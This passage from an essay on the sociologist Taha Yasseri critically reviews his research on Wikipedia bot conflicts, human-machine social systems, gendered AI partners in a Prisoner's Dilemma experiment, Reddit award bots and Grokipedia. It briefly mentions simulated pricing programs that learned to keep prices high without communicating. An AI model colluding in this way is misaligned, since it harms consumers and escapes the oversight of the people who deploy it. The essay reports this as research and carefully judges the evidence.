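In August 2017 the heads of more than 100 technology companies warned the United Nations about autonomous weapons. In response, Yasseri argued in *Never mind killer robots* (2017), an article for The Conversation, that the greater threat came from the machines themselves. He wrote that even simple, well-behaved bots can surprise people when there are many of them, and that the unpredictability grows exponentially as more join the system and increases further when each bot has more autonomy. For example, he said, nobody knows how a self-driving car trained in Germany would deal with the unwritten rules of Italian roads and with cars trained in Italy.

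The bot study supports part of this argument. Mathbot and FrescoBot show that two harmless programs can together do something that neither owner intended, and that people can take years to notice. But the study did not measure unpredictability, and someone who knew the rules of both programs could have predicted exactly what they would do. It also did not test whether problems grow with the number of bots. Its closest evidence was a comparison between editions, which found that exchanges were more balanced in the smaller ones. The team took this to suggest that conflict was more likely where there were fewer bots. All the bots had very little autonomy, so the study can't show what happens when autonomy increases.

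Two other claims in the article are too strong. Yasseri wrote that human editors would have resolved the bots' disputes much sooner, although his own work in Budapest had found human disputes that never settled. He also wrote that bots collaborated much more efficiently on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, and that only differences between the people running them could explain this. Most of that gap came from how much the bots edited. The rest could reflect the people running them, the mix of tasks, or the editions' naming rules.

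These records cannot separate such explanations, because language editions differ in many ways at once. They show who reverted whom and when, but not why. Tsvetkova and colleagues had written in their 2016 study of human editors that it is extremely hard to make causal claims from observational data. Wikidata provided something closer to a test, because it removed the bots' task of maintaining links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker reported that reverts between bots on Chinese Wikipedia articles fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. This suggests that the links were the main source of reverts, although they noted that rules for bots had also become stricter. To find out whether adding bots or giving them more autonomy causes more trouble, a researcher would have to change one of these at a time and compare the results.

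## Dublin since 2020: experiments and the sociology of humans and machines

In Dublin, Yasseri made experiments of this kind a regular part of his work. At University College Dublin he led the Sociology of Humans and Machines laboratory (SOHAM). University College Dublin's *SOHAM* lists behavioural experiments, agent-based models and machine learning among the laboratory's methods. He later became a professor and deputy head of the School of Sociology. The Irish Research Council gave him a Laureate award for ANNETTE, a project on "Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Collective Intelligence". Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make judgements together. Yasseri is interested in how AI could join human teams or manage them.

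On 1 August 2024 he became the first Workday Professor of Technology and Society, a post that Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin share. He also became director of their new joint centre, which has the same name as his old laboratory. On 28 April 2025 he received a Professorial Fellowship at Trinity, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Taha Yasseri Awarded Professorial Fellowship* (2025).

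### Workday's role

Workday, which sells organisations software for managing staff and money, put €2 million into the chair, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Taha Yasseri named inaugural Workday Professor for Technology and Society at Trinity* (2024). Yasseri has described the company's role inconsistently. In TheCity.ie's *Technology and Society*, he said that Workday had donated money to the universities and that this was "the extent of their involvement", although he also expected informal conversations with the company to benefit both sides. In Armstrong's *Prof. Taha Yasseri Interview*, for Trinity, he called the relationship a crucial part of his position. He expected to "co-create practical applications" with Workday from his findings, and to gain industry insights and real-world data in return.

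He told both interviewers that he has academic freedom, but developing applications together goes well beyond a donation. The difference matters because his research overlaps with Workday's business. For example, he and his colleague Hao Cui have studied how people judge AI managers. His recent papers acknowledge Workday's support, and nothing in them suggests that the company influenced a result. Neither interview explains which data or applications he had in mind.

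### One social system

The centre's research programme comes largely from the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, which a journal published as *A New Sociology of Humans and Machines*. Its main assumption is that people and machines form a single human-machine social system, a group or network in which people and autonomous machines interact and affect one another. The team distinguishes three ways in which machines can change what happens in such a system:

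- Machines behave differently from people. A trading program reacts faster than a human trader, which can change a market even if nobody knows the program is there.
- People treat machines differently from other people, and machines also respond to one another. In simulations, pricing programs that learn by trial and error have come to keep prices high without communicating.
- The presence of machines can change how people treat each other.

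Yasseri and colleagues illustrate the third and least obvious effect in their 2026 chapter with an experiment by Shirado and colleagues, in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles. Automatic steering made the drivers less likely to take turns giving way, and this continued after the experimenters switched the automation off.

According to the review, researchers should study interactions among machines because tests of one machine with one person can miss serious problems. Driverless cars trained on human driving may cause traffic jams when they meet each other. Trading programs tend to react in similar ways to the same public information. They worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, in which share prices suddenly plunged, though they did not start it.

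In one experiment, bots that acted slightly at random helped people coordinate faster when the bots occupied central positions in a scale-free network, the type of network Yasseri had studied for his master's thesis. Conflicts became rarer even between people who had no direct contact with a bot, and the bots helped even when participants knew they were bots. In a different coordination game, bots trained to imitate people made groups perform worse.

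Tsvetkova and colleagues chose examples to illustrate their framework rather than searching the literature systematically, so their review makes a good case that these effects can occur but can't show how common they are. Most of the machines it covers were simple. It leaves out recommender systems, which choose what people see online, but the 2026 chapter includes them.

### What the 2026 chapter adds

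In the 2026 chapter, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner examine how machines change three familiar social processes. The first is categorisation. A designer can give a program a name, a voice and a gender, and people may then judge it by the stereotypes they apply to one another. Cui and Yasseri found that people who missed out on an award judged their manager especially harshly when the manager was presented as a female AI.

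People may also expect a machine to cooperate but not feel obliged to return the favour. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, participants played repeatedly with a person or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

A program's authority depends partly on the rules of the organisation using it. Suppose a program recommends how to divide work among staff. A manager might treat its output as advice, or might make it the default and require staff to justify any exception. The program has far more influence in the second case, although its abilities are the same.

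The chapter also separates what a machine does from what people think it means. A program can follow a cooperative strategy without feeling any obligation, and staff can obey its output without the program understanding its role. Yasseri and colleagues therefore do not infer human intentions or moral commitments from a machine's behaviour. This caution usefully corrects some of Yasseri's own language. When the 2024 review came out, Irish Tech News quoted him as saying that agency and social cognition were "no longer exclusive to humans". The caution also applies to the claim that Wikipedia's bots "fight".

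### An AI partner's assigned gender

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) tested categorisation in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, which the journal iScience published in December 2025. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and only 30 if both defected, but defecting was tempting because a player who defected against a cooperator earned 100.

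In July 2023 the team recruited 402 people in the United Kingdom, 223 women and 179 men. Each played ten rounds, supposedly with a new partner every time. In the eight main rounds, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Every participant saw all eight combinations in random order. The partners did not exist, and a computer chose their moves at random.

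Participants also predicted each partner's move, which helped separate two reasons for defecting. A player who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, but one who defects while expecting defection may simply not trust the partner. The last column of the table is calculated from the team's figures.

| Partner's label | Cooperation with "humans" | Cooperation with "AI" | Exploitation, share of defections | Exploitation, share of all choices |
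|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% | 20% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% | 11% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 22% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 19% |

Gender labels affected cooperation much more than the distinction between humans and AI did. Participants cooperated in 52 per cent of rounds with "humans" and 49 per cent with "AI", a difference that could be due to chance. Their reasons for defecting differed more. Exploitation made up 29.5 per cent of defections against "humans" and 40.6 per cent against "AI", or about 14 and 21 per cent of all choices.

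Bazazi and colleagues emphasise the exploitation of female partners, especially female AI. Exploitation accounted for the largest share of defections against female partners, but participants defected against them less often than against anyone else. As a share of all choices, participants exploited non-binary partners slightly more than female ones. Male partners stood out because participants seldom expected them to cooperate, and so had fewer chances to exploit them.

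Two of the team's claims go beyond these figures. The team concludes that giving AI a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it, because earlier studies with genderless AI found a larger gap between humans and machines. In the team's own experiment, however, bots without a gender did about as well as the average gendered bot (48.5 against 47.6 per cent). The team also writes in the abstract that participants distrusted male AI more than male humans, but reports the most distrust towards male humans in the results section.

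The evidence for the basic effect of the labels is much stronger. Each participant met every label in random order, and the partners' moves followed no pattern, so the labels are the only plausible cause of the differences in cooperation. Wikipedia's records don't allow this comparison, because bots and people there also do different work.

But playing a one-off game for an average bonus of £3.91 is very different from using a voice assistant every day. The label was on the screen throughout each round, which may have made gender seem more important than it usually would. Participants may also have doubted that their "human" partners were real, although the team added random waits of one to five seconds to make them more believable. All the participants came from one country. Nobody played the same partner twice, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would fade as people got to know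 a bot.

### Awards from bots on Reddit

Yasseri also helped run an experiment on the discussion site Reddit, described in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards to users to test whether praise from a person or a bot would make them more active, and whether any effect would spread to others.

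The team selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest forums, and randomly assigned them to nine groups of 263 to 275. A control group received nothing. Users in the other eight groups received a badge worth one dollar and a short message. The message came from an apparently human account in four groups, and from an account that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop" in the other four. Within each set of four, the message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the user had won a lottery.

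Random assignment was essential because good writers probably attract both more awards and more replies. Without it, a comparison of users with and without awards could not separate the effect of an award from the effect of good writing.

Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot. None of the eight kinds of award increased the number or total length of a user's contributions over the next 12 hours. Users who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions, wrote less text and used a less positive tone than the control group. Users whom the apparent human praised for moral integrity later received more votes from others.

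The evidence for these last effects is weak. The team had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results, and they acknowledged that the effect of moral praise disappears under stricter tests. The apparent harm from the bot's lottery is also doubtful. Comparing eight groups with the control group on nine outcomes makes 72 tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four statistically significant results, and the team found four. This estimate is rough because several outcomes overlap.

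Oda and colleagues also looked separately at users who had written back, since they had clearly seen the message. In this group, moral praise from the apparent human was followed by more contributions than in the control group. But people who reply to a stranger's message are probably already more active on Reddit at the time, so selecting them brings back the kind of bias that random assignment had removed.

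An earlier experiment on Reddit had found that awards increased activity. That experiment used anonymous awards and larger groups, and Reddit has since replaced its award system. Reddit also changed its award notifications halfway through the new experiment, so the results may apply only to one platform during a period of change. A larger sample would help, but the team decided that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the users had not given informed consent, the "human" accounts involved mild deception, and the awards seemed to bring no benefit.

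Both experiments varied what people believed about the other party. They did not vary the number of machines or their autonomy, so they do not test Yasseri's 2017 claim that machines become less predictable as their number and autonomy increase.

### Public statements on AI

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and had fewer references per word. Some closely followed Wikipedia, while others differed sharply and tended to cite news media further to the right, mainly on history, religion, literature and art.

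Shortly before Grokipedia's launch, Yasseri (2025) predicted in *Grokipedia* that such an encyclopedia would reproduce the biases in its training data and hide disagreement behind fluent prose. The first prediction was partly right. Grokipedia as a whole still drew on left-leaning news sources, much as Wikipedia did, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), but copying does not explain its shift to the right on some subjects. In the same press release, Yasseri said there was a "dire need for transparency, oversight, and regulation" of AI-generated information. The comparison supports the case for transparency, but it did not measure whether Grokipedia misleads or harms its readers.

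Yasseri often says that the public has a distorted picture of AI. He told Armstrong that there was "a lot of myth, fear, and over-excitement" around it. In his inaugural lecture on 1 April 2025, he blamed Hollywood and "short-sighted commercial interests", and warned that public narratives shape regulation. According to Trinity College Dublin's account of the lecture, he also discussed how treating AI as human can reinforce biases towards machines and in wider society. His gender experiment supports the claim about biases towards machines, but it did not test whether habits formed with bots carry over to people.

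Yasseri's clearest statement on the largest risks of AI is in the 2024 review he wrote with Tsvetkova and others. They advise policymakers to approach AI "not as a single existential threat" but as many different machines and algorithms. They want regulators to protect this diversity, because systems that share information and goals can fail together. The flash crash is reasonable evidence for that concern. But they do not examine whether one very capable system could threaten humanity, so the review gives no reason to dismiss that danger.

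Yasseri wants safety rules to come quickly. He told TheCity.ie that electricity went unregulated in the United States for nearly 50 years after its commercial introduction, while people died and buildings burned down, and he hoped that AI regulation would not take as long. He thought the European Union was ahead of the rest of the world because of its AI Act, but had still not done much. He also said that society cannot regulate AI without first understanding it. Regulators could face a long wait if they need evidence from experiments like the one on Reddit, where data collection took about nine months while the platform was changing.
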